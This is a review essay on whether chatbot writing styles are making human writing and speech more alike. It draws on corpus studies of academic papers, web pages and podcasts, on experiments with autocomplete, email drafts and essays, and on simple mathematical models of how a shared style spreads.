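Academic writing has the longest records, and in them ChatGPT looks less like the start of a trend. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. The 2024 papers, submitted in September 2023, were the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT.

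The researchers compared 2021–2023 with 2024–2026 and ranked the difference against 37 earlier three-year changes. Words grew longer and the prose became harder to read, both by more than in any earlier period. A classifier given only the frequencies of function words, such as "of" and "while", ranked a random later paper above a random earlier one about 86% of the time, so the change wasn't only in subject matter. With 2014 as a false dividing date, the figure was 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

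Kosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the prose of CHI papers has not become homogeneous. Vocabulary grew more varied, by 18.9% on one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. Both findings describe variation within each paper, so they don't conflict with Sourati and colleagues' finding that variance between texts fell.

One of their measures does compare papers with each other. It is the share of distinct four-word sequences that appear in at least two papers from a sample of 25. This averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. This small rise in shared phrasing began three CHI conferences before ChatGPT could have caused it and ended when chatbot use was probably at its highest.

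Such studies can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the analysis found that shared phrasing was declining, but only because the software had read the publisher's copyright notice as part of the text in 20 of the 25 papers sampled from 2020.

Words in CHI papers also started getting longer early, in 2021 or 2022. Kosch and colleagues think AI accelerated a change that was already happening. But CHI nearly tripled in size during these years, and newcomers may write differently from established authors. The researchers didn't follow the same authors over time, which would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of newcomers.

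Another sign of convergence would be that an author's native language becomes harder to identify from their writing. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two language models to predict an author's native language from a research abstract. They used eight groups, counting American and British English separately, and tested the models on 1,200 abstracts about language technology. One model was correct for 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. The other model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%.

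Most of that decline happened before chatbots. Accuracy fell significantly between the first period and 2016–2022, when good machine translation became widely available. The fall after 2022 was small and could have been chance for both models, though with 400 abstracts in each period the test could have missed a modest effect. Abstracts by Chinese and French authors didn't follow the overall decline, and one model increasingly misclassified British authors as American.

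Utami and Sasano then had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, and accuracy fell more than it actually had over the years. Evidently, researchers don't yet have models rewrite their abstracts completely, or they undo many of the changes afterwards.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) finds a more sudden change. Papers from outside the United States that showed signs of AI assistance began moving closer to American scientific English only after ChatGPT's release. The shift was small, partly because the average similarity was already above 0.8. The study identifies AI-assisted papers by telltale words, so it covers authors whose AI use is visible in their writing, while Utami and Sasano sampled authors whether or not they used AI. An effect that is clear among visible AI users could easily look faint in that broader sample.

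*More of the same?* (2026) is the broadest of these studies and the most cautious about causes. It counts how many scientific papers contain passages that closely resemble passages in recent work. In all eight of its searches, the share in 2025 was above the 2015–2020 average, but the matches weren't much closer than before. The study describes AI as probably the latest mechanism behind an older trend, and leaves separating AI's effect from that trend to future work.

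### News and the web

Evidence from outside universities is more limited. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared online news from 2018 and 2024. Words typical of chatbots had become more common, which suggests that AI had influenced the writing. But one of three measures of vocabulary showed more diversity in 2024, and the other two hardly changed. The researchers found no homogenization and suggested that future studies use different measures.

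That is a reasonable suggestion, because all three measure lexical diversity, and a text can use a wide vocabulary while becoming more similar to other texts. The result is therefore evidence against an impoverished vocabulary in the news, but it provides little evidence about whether articles now sound alike. Comparing two years also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in journalism over that period.

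Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many web pages are older than ChatGPT, and among pages with a publication date after its release the figure was 35%. In early 2026, the rate was about 9% on commercial (.com) sites and about 1% on university (.edu) and government (.gov) sites.

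The Pew Research Center, where the researchers work, notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and that those pages are not a random sample, so the 35% figure may not hold for all recent pages. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. A more accurate commercial detector showed much the same upward trend.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some habits that people associate with chatbots, on pages published since ChatGPT's release.

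| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Two thirds of the rise in AI-typical words came between the first two readings. Few pages can have been new enough to count in early 2023, so the first reading may be unreliable, and the increases in the table could be too large or too small. The word list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", which people use for many other reasons. Em dashes have a clearer pattern, since their use didn't start to climb until 2025.

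### Lists, headings and dashes

Bullet points, headings and bold type are the most visible parts of a chatbot's default style, but almost nobody has measured whether they have spread. The collections above are badly suited to measuring this, because an abstract is a single paragraph, a podcast has no layout, and CHI papers follow the conference's template. Bestvater and colleagues removed the code that marks headings and lists before analysing the text of web pages.

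Punctuation is the nearest thing to layout in these records, but dashes are hard to count over a long period. In CHI papers, the em dash seems to disappear and reappear between years because volumes were scanned and typeset differently. Kosch and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every kind of dash between words together. The total stayed between about 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000 words for more than four decades, then jumped from 1.2 in 2025 to 2.1 in 2026, a striking change that rests on one year's papers.

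There are few before-and-after measurements of formatting in workplace documents and computer code. Companies seldom share their memos and reports with researchers, and web archives don't include pages behind a login. This gap is serious because an office memo is where someone would most plausibly paste in a chatbot's bulleted list. AI may well have changed how professional documents look, but the evidence so far is mostly people's impressions.

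### AI text, AI editing and imitation

Habits typical of AI writing may become more common in a collection because models wrote some of the texts, people had models edit their drafts, or people picked up the habits and now write that way unaided. The cause matters when judging whether a shared norm is forming, since people who stop using chatbots stop producing AI-written and AI-edited text but keep any habits they have learned.

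Written records rarely show whether AI wrote a text or only edited it. Pew's detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The 10% of pages they counted therefore includes human texts with substantial AI editing as well as pages written entirely by AI.

A study of student writing comes closer to identifying editing by chatbot. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes Mak and Walasek's analysis of 4,820 student research reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the reports' vocabulary and formality shifted and their tone became more positive. Several of the same changes appeared when the researchers had a GPT model rewrite reports from before ChatGPT. This would be expected if students were running their drafts through a chatbot, but students who had read a lot of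 chatbot prose and imitated it would produce the same changes.

In 2024, "delve" was nearly as common in CHI papers that never mention language models (0.59 uses per 10,000 words) as in those that do (0.76). This rules out the explanation that authors were only quoting chatbots in research about chatbots.

### The decline of "delve"

The history of "delve" shows that people react to the default style as well as absorb it. Geng and Trotta tracked words in all arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and a few similar words became more common after ChatGPT's release, then began to decline in April 2024. Researchers published papers that March and April naming such words as signs of AI. The use of "significant", which chatbots also favour, kept rising, while the use of "is" and "are", which chatbots tend to remove, kept falling.

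One possible reason for the turn is that OpenAI changed its models. Geng and Trotta think this can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o came out in May and its effect on published abstracts would have appeared even later. They suggest that authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that might reveal it. That would explain why "significant" stayed in use, since people don't take it as evidence of a chatbot.

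CHI papers show the same pattern over a longer period. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years, so the fall in "delve" is not enough to show that AI use at CHI had ended.

The decline means that a default style doesn't simply accumulate in people's writing. Once readers connect a word with chatbots, using it reflects badly on the writer, and writers who know this avoid it. But they can avoid only what they notice, and a gradual loss of "is" and "are" is almost impossible to notice in one's own prose. The less conspicuous parts of the style may therefore last longest.

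### Words in unscripted speech

Speech is a better test of imitation than writing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a spontaneous conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. For the July 2026 version, they started with 1.4 million English-language episodes and kept 824,634, or about 737,000 hours. They removed monologues, then used a classifier trained on hesitations, repetitions and similar signs to remove conversations that sounded scripted.

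To find the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, the researchers had GPT models edit texts from before its release and recorded which words the models added most often relative to the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

They then had to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for the word out of other words:

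estimated use of "delve" = w₁ × use of word 1 + w₂ × use of word 2 + …

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mixture matched the use of "delve" as closely as possible in the years before the release. They kept the weights fixed and tracked the mixture after the release. If "delve" rises well above the mixture after that point, something has affected "delve" that did not affect the other words. The researchers built the mixture from words for which ChatGPT has almost no preference. They left out close synonyms of "delve" because ChatGPT might have changed the use of those too.

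| Podcasts | Use of "delve" against the estimate, 13–18 months after release | In the last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was strongest where people probably used ChatGPT most, and sports podcasts had no rise. The estimates are rough. The plausible range for science and technology is 22% to 63%, and the result for education narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

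Like "delve", many other words that ChatGPT favoured became more common in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 it favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise. This is evidence against the possibility that the words were already becoming more common and ChatGPT merely reflected that trend.

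In the last months of the data, which end in April 2026, podcasters said "delve" less than the estimate implies they would have without ChatGPT. This suggests that some speakers now avoid the word, since one would expect its use only to return to its old level if ChatGPT had simply stopped promoting it. However, later GPT models also use "delve" less than people do, which could have reduced its use in speech. The increases in "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have lasted.

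This is good evidence that chatbots have changed how some people talk, but it can't show that each speaker learned the words directly from a chatbot. A podcaster may have picked up "delve" from a colleague's AI-edited report or from another podcast. This hardly matters for the spread of a norm, and indirect transmission would, if anything, extend a chatbot's influence to people who never use one. However, podcast hosts and their guests are an unusual group, and more frequent use of a few words doesn't show that speech is converging in general.

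### An experiment with 496 people

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a short exchange with a chatbot can change the words a person uses. They recruited 496 native English speakers online for a picture game. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described a picture in writing, and the participant had to pick it out and then describe it aloud. The participants did not know that the researchers had told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant.

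During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Afterwards, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

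Random assignment makes the cause clear, which the podcast records alone can't do. Since so few participants noticed, the effect doesn't seem to depend on admiring the chatbot or wanting to sound like it. People pick up words from each other in much the same way, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as comparable in size to that in human conversation.

The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether anyone still said "mug" the next day. It also used pairs of everyday words that participants already knew, and switching between them takes little effort and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Yakura and colleagues ask whether chatbots might pass on habits of thought in the same way, but a preference for "mug" is weak evidence that someone would also adopt a chatbot's way of giving advice.

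## Controlled experiments on people who write with AI

Researchers who study published writing can't separate a chatbot's effect on a text from the habits of the people who choose to use one. Those people may be more hurried, less confident in English, or already inclined towards a smooth professional style. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the tool. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference between their texts comes from the tool.

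This protection covers only what the researchers assign. They can give half of the participants a chatbot, but each participant still decides how much to use it. Comparing heavy users with people who had no chatbot therefore has the same weakness as the records, and some of the most striking experimental results come from such comparisons.

### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether an AI model pulls people's writing towards one culture's style. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had spent their whole lives in one country, and randomly gave some of them autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words each. The first three covered a favourite food,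 public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. When writers with autocomplete paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey, and they could press tab to accept it.

The researchers' instructions to the model didn't mention any culture, but its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival was always Christmas. It made Indian suggestions only after the writer had typed something that pointed to India. In an earlier check, adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" had made no noticeable difference, so Western suggestions were already the default.

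To compare the essays, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers (3,072 of them here) so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. The similarity of texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists when each is drawn as an arrow. Two lists whose arrows point in the same direction score 1. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

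A similarity score doesn't show which group's writing changed, so the researchers also compared writers in one country who had suggestions with writers in the other who had none. Suggestions brought the Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and the Americans' essays 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both groups' writing changed, and the Indians' apparently changed more. These figures are less precise than they look, because each essay appears in dozens of pairs and the statistical tests treat every pair as separate evidence.

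A second test avoids that problem. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American essays 90.6% of the time when people wrote alone and 83.5% of the time when they had AI suggestions. Part of this drop might have come from Indians writing about sushi instead of biryani, so the researchers repeated the test on only the leave requests, which mention no foods or festivals. Accuracy was 82.9% without suggestions and 60% with them. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only 53 emails in one condition and 65 in the other, but the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the drop, because grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

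The essays about Diwali show what kind of detail changed. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, liked Diwali "because of the lights and sweets" and called it a time of "happiness and warmth". The second essay still mentions lamps and fireworks, but it doesn't mention a goddess, and much of it could equally describe Christmas. Two essays by different people only illustrate a pattern, and the counts of what participants chose are suggestive at best. No Indian participant without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food and three with suggestions did, while the share who chose Christmas hardly changed.

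Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions, but the time savings don't support this. Indians cut their average time per piece by 35%, from 278 to 180 seconds, and Americans cut theirs by 30%, from 232 to 161 seconds. This difference could easily be due to chance. Americans show a larger gain only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw in a task and Americans 19%, and the model supplied about 53% of the text in Indian essays and 42% in American ones.

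So Indians needed more suggestions to get a similar benefit. The researchers think the suggestions suited Indians less well, though they say Indians may also have accepted some that saved little time. They point out that Indians altered an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. But they tested that gap on 100 resamplings of the same data, which can make even a small chance difference look statistically significant.

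### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

Chatbots usually write a whole text rather than suggest the next ten words, and most professional writing has a reader who expects certain courtesies. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied full AI drafts of such writing in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees write three emails to a boss, each in their own language: one asking for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one objecting to a change in how a project collected data, and one refusing to lead a new client proposal.

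Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft and edit or ignore it. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and deferential. In the direct request for leave, missing the wedding is "truly not an option for me". The indirect version includes "I apologize for this selfish request". The researchers scored every email by how many markers of indirectness and politeness it had per 100 words, counting features such as hedges, apologies, polite forms of request and deference to the boss's authority.

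When they wrote alone, the Japanese participants used more of these markers than the Americans, mainly more apologies, polite requests and intensifiers such as "sincerely", but this pattern changed with the drafts.

| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 86.9% |
| Japanese | Indirect | +0.23 | 90.4% |
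| American | Direct | −0.53 | 94.5% |
| American | Indirect | +4.90 | 93.7% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Almost everyone submitted something close to the draft, so people whose own style was further from it changed more. The researchers' statistical model supports this: for each extra marker per 100 words in a person's unaided email, the change was 0.93 lower, so the finished emails of a polite writer and a blunt one from the same country hardly differed. Some of this pattern would have appeared even without the draft, because one email about a different situation is a rough measure of someone's style.

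Japanese participants resisted the direct draft slightly, keeping less of it than of the indirect one, possibly because sounding abrupt to a superior is riskier in a Japanese office. About half of them found the indirect draft more natural, while 19% found the direct one more natural. Americans showed no clear difference in how much of each draft they kept, and 40% found both equally natural.

The experiment shows the effect of a mismatched draft, but it provides less evidence of how mismatched an ordinary draft is. The researchers generated 54 drafts with three models and picked those with the greatest contrast, to make an effect easier to detect. All the direct drafts came from English prompts and all the indirect ones from Japanese prompts, and the researchers translated them for the other group. Someone in Osaka would normally write the prompt in Japanese, and the models already adjusted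 somewhat to the prompt's language. Across the 54 drafts, Japanese prompts produced 10.48 markers per 100 words and English prompts 7.75. The choice of model mattered slightly more, with averages ranging from 7.33 for GPT-5.5 to 10.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The results also apply only to people willing to use a draft. Sakai and colleagues excluded anyone who hadn't opened both drafts, which removed 3% of the Japanese participants and 36% of the Americans. Some of those who opened neither draft said they wanted to express what they really felt. Participants never sent the emails, so they didn't risk annoying a real boss by submitting a draft unchanged. The unaided email always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones, but neither would make the two drafts shift the emails in opposite directions.

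### Neutral essays and the loss of voice

Abdulhai and colleagues studied essays, which, unlike an email to a boss, require the writer to decide what to argue. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. The researchers then grouped the 55 by the participants' own estimates of how much text the model had written, checked against their conversations with it. The 28 participants below 40%, including those who asked it only for information or advice, counted as light users, and the other 27 as heavy users.

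The share of essays that took neither side, as classified by GPT-4o, was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns, a third more adjectives, and more statistics and expert opinion. They read less like the view of a particular person. Light users' essays resembled those of people without a chatbot.

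Heavy users noticed part of the change. They rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result and reported just as much trouble organizing their thoughts. A developer who asked only about satisfaction would not have detected the loss of voice.

Participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, which weakens the finding about neutrality. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one alone. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, because access was assigned at random. The difference between these groups would presumably be smaller, since about half of the 55 wrote much as the control group did. Self-selection is a less convincing explanation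 for the result about voice, because people who write an essay themselves seldom feel that it sounds like someone else.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested revision on 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments, so the researchers could compare the three models' revisions with the student's own response to the same comments. The students made small changes in many directions. When asked for a general revision, all three models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students had, cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives.

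The researchers also report large changes from a prompt meant to get minimal edits, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is a request for a new version. The essays changed much less when the researchers asked for a grammar revision. On one measure of meaning, without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini shifted essays by 0.240 with the "minimal" prompt and 0.051 with the grammar prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.347 and 0.039.

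A writer can therefore avoid most of the shift with these models by asking for lighter edits. But in the rewriting test by Sourati and colleagues, which used older models and a different measure, asking for grammar corrections often reduced the variety among texts about as much as asking for a rephrase. A grammar correction can also damage an argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready.

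### How much people change what they are given

The participants in the email study kept nearly all of the draft, but they had little reason to change it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave writers a reason by offering bonuses. In one trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat with GPT-5 mini. A random half of the participants could earn the bonus for originality compared with other entrants, and the other half for technical quality.

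Of the people with the chatbot, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft of the story and 83% for at least one of the pitch. These drafts were very similar to one another, and the stories often began with "I woke up". Most participants edited a draft or sent the model more specific requests. The texts they submitted were much more varied than the drafts, but on most measures still more alike than texts by people writing alone.

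The bonus for originality made the pitches more varied. The stories also became more varied, but that difference could have been chance. In both trials, people with a chatbot still produced less varied texts than people without one. Those paid for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. Story writers spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, but variety didn't increase comparably, so their own editing seems to have mattered more than better instructions. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more heavily and produced more similar texts. The researchers didn't assign experience, so it may not be the cause, but the result doesn't support the hope that people will learn to avoid the default style with practice.

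Tests of unedited drafts therefore overstate how alike people's finished texts become. How much they overstate it depends on what the writer gains from being original. Novelists and job applicants have reason to stand out, but few people do when writing an email about annual leave, so the default style may survive best in routine office writing.

People can also end up with similar texts when they write every word themselves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers only AI-generated ideas for a story. Readers judged the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but the stories resembled each other more. A plainer or more varied default style would not prevent this, because the similarity is in the content.

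The experiments can't show whether full drafts make people's texts more alike than short suggestions do, because their tasks, participants and measures differed. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) observes that earlier work rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes.

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* pools 61 results from 19 studies and finds a small average homogenizing effect across creative tasks, 0.334 standard deviations. A related review, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, finds stronger effects where the task limits the range of sensible answers. Much professional writing is limited in this way, although the review covers creative work.

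Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, and GPT-4o's tendency to suggest pizza and Christmas might not appear in a newer one. But newer models aren't necessarily more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and concluded that they are becoming less creative on open-ended tasks.

### Writing in a second language

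Help with wording can greatly benefit people who work in a second language. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment offers some randomized evidence on this because it included Indian participants, and English is not the native language of most Indians. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants finished each piece about 100 seconds sooner. Nobody rated the clarity of their essays. They made fewer grammatical errors, but that difference could have been due to chance.

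Evidence about the quality of the writing comes from a much larger but observational study. Ali Furkan Kalay of Macquarie University analysed more than a million arXiv abstracts and sorted their authors into native and non-native English speakers by the origins of their names. After ChatGPT's release, measures of vocabulary and readability changed sharply for both groups, in a direction Kalay interprets as more sophisticated writing. Non-native speakers gained more on every measure. Names are a poor guide to first language, since a Californian whose grandparents came from Korea could count as non-native. The scores also don't show whether readers understood the papers better or editors accepted more of them.

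In the autocomplete experiment, Indians writing without suggestions used a smaller share of distinct words than Americans did. With suggestions, their share rose and the difference disappeared. This change is an improvement by Kalay's standard but a loss of distinctiveness by that of Agarwal and colleagues. Which description is right depends partly on whether any standard variety of English can be neutral. A researcher whose paper will go to an English-speaking reviewer may still have good reason to want the change.

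Writers may be able to get the help without all of the convergence, though. Corrected grammar did not account for the Indian essays' move towards American style, and in the revision test, asking only for grammar fixes changed the essays much less than asking for a rewrite. A second-language writer who wants fewer errors could ask for grammar fixes alone and keep most of the original wording. The model's style is harder to avoid for someone who needs help finding the words.

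### After the chatbot is gone

Experiments can test whether people keep writing like a chatbot after they stop using one. In the word game by Yakura and colleagues, people kept using a chatbot's word for at least a few minutes. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed people for about a month.

The researchers randomly assigned 61 university students to two groups. Every day for a week, each student spent three minutes listing uses for an everyday object and then worked on a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. One group could use ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Nobody could use it on days 1 and 7, or on day 30, when the students listed uses for a sponge. The table gives the average similarity of the lists of uses, which the researchers calculated with the same cosine formula but a different embedding model.

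| Day | ChatGPT group had ChatGPT | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 | Yes | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT made the students' answers better and more alike. The improvement had largely gone by day 7, but the ChatGPT group's answers on day 30 were still more similar to one another than the control group's were. Liu and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT had a lasting effect on the variety of the students' ideas.

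There is little evidence for that conclusion. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, although one would expect a lingering effect to fade. It comes from a single three-minute task and could be a chance result of that group's answers for a sponge. Another of the researchers' measures, the spread of the answers on a two-dimensional map, showed practically no difference on day 7. As in the autocomplete study, comparing every pair of answers makes a small number of people look like a large amount of data. The researchers note that all the participants were university students and that there was only one follow-up.

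*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, found little sign that AI's influence on style lasts. Some students had AI access while they learned about a topic and wrote an essay on it, and a week later all of them wrote another essay without AI. In the second essays, the effects on similarity were near zero and an AI detector found no traces of AI writing. The students who had used AI wrote slightly better second essays, by 0.24 standard deviations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. However, one session may be too little to form a habit, and the students in the longer study had practised with ChatGPT for five days.

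The longer study also measured ideas rather than tone, layout or politeness. Sakai and colleagues did not test whether an American who submits an apologetic AI draft later goes back to writing bluntly. They suggest recording people's writing before, during and after a longer period of using an AI assistant.

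## Mathematical models of how a shared style spreads

Experiments measure how much a chatbot changes one person's writing in one sitting. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people share a default style, whether they learn from it, and whether new differences between writers keep arising. Mathematical models combine these influences to show what follows from a set of assumptions, so their numbers aren't forecasts.

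### One default for everyone

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows the basic mechanism. Score each person's style on one scale, such as how often they apologize in emails, and suppose that a finished text blends the writer's style with the chatbot's:

style of the text = (1 − w) × writer's own style + w × default

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the chatbot and 1 for someone who pastes in its answer unchanged. A shared default adds the same amount to every text, so texts differ only through their writers' own styles, and each difference shrinks to (1 − w) of its former size. Variance is based on squared differences, so it shrinks to (1 − w)² of its former value. When w is 0.2, variance falls by 36%, even though each text is still 80% the writer's own.

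The variance falls by the same amount whether the default is curt or effusive, and only the resulting average differs. By the same formula, the 21–50% fall that Sourati and colleagues measured when models rewrote texts corresponds to a w of about 0.11 to 0.29.

The result also depends on how evenly people use the chatbot. Suppose that one text in five comes straight from it and people write the other four unaided. The average w is still 0.2, but the variance falls by only 20% if the default matches the average human style. If the default is more than about 1.1 standard deviations from that average, the variance rises even though a fifth of the texts are now identical in style, because the texts form two separate groups.

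### Different defaults for different users

If users get different defaults, the formula needs two more terms:

variance of texts = (1 − w)²V + w²M + 2w(1 − w)C

V is the variance of the writers' own styles and M is the variance of the defaults they receive. C is the covariance between the styles and the defaults, which is positive if people tend to get defaults that resemble their own style. w is 0.2 throughout the table.

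| Defaults | Fall in variance |
|---|---|
| One shared default | 36% |
| As varied as the writers, assigned at random | 32% |
| As varied as the writers, correlation of 0.5 with their styles | 16% |
| As varied as the writers, correlation of 1 | None |
| A quarter as varied (M = V/4), correlation of 0.5 | 27% |

Random variety in defaults helps very little, because the default makes up a fifth of each text and its variance is therefore weighted by 0.2², or 4%. Randomly assigned defaults would need nine times the variance of people's own styles to prevent any fall in overall variance. Matching defaults to users works much better because it preserves part of what makes each writer different. The last row may be closer to current conditions, given how similar different developers' models are.

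### Learning and new variation

The model so far assumes that writers' own styles stay the same, so texts would regain their variety as soon as people stopped using the chatbot. If people learn from the chatbot, their unaided writing changes too.

People also influence each other without chatbots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone keeps 90% of their distance from the common norm each year, so that 0.9², or 81%, of the variance survives. New jobs, new slang and different reading add back 0.19, which keeps the variance steady at 1. Then a chatbot strengthens the pull towards the norm, and people keep only 80% of their distance:

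next year's variance = 0.64 × this year's variance + 0.19

The variance falls from 1 to 0.83, then 0.72, then 0.65, and settles at 0.53. Each year the pull removes a fixed share of the remaining variance, so it removes less as the variance falls, while the amount of new variation stays the same. At 0.53 the amount removed equals the amount added. The variance would reach zero only if new differences stopped arising, but it would settle below 0.53 if fewer arose, for example because children learned to write mainly from AI text.

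If these people also let the chatbot supply a fifth of each text's style, the variance of their finished texts would be 0.64 × 0.53, or 0.34. Without the chatbot, the variance would return to 0.53 at once but take years to get close to 1 again.

### The linguistic monoculture model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, develop a fuller model of repeated use. They describe a style as a set of proportions, such as how often a writer chooses each of several words or constructions. Each author also has a preferred style that never changes. At every step, authors move part of the way towards a target:

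target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI model's style

Here λ is the pressure to conform. If everyone shares one unchanging AI model and has the same λ, the differences between authors eventually shrink to (1 − λ) times the differences between their preferences. So λ has the same effect as w in the illustration, and a separate adaptation rate affects only how long the change takes. Unless λ is 1, some variety survives because authors remain attached to their preferred styles, whereas in the earlier case it survives because of new variation. The variety that this attachment preserves would disappear if people came to prefer the chatbot's style.

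When all authors conform equally to an AI model's style, retraining the model on their writing doesn't make them write any more alike. The shared norm moves from the developer's original style to an average of the authors' preferred styles, but the authors stay just as far apart. When conformity varies, the authors who conform least have more influence on the norm, because more of their own style enters the training data. In the simulations with unequal conformity, retraining reduced variety from about 0.083 to 0.067 on a measure based on squared differences.

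Personalization preserves more variety. If each author has a separate AI model that takes a share ρ of its learning from that author's writing and the rest from everyone's, differences between authors shrink to (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) of their original size. With λ at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the variance falls by 21% instead of 36%, and with ρ at 1 it doesn't fall at all.

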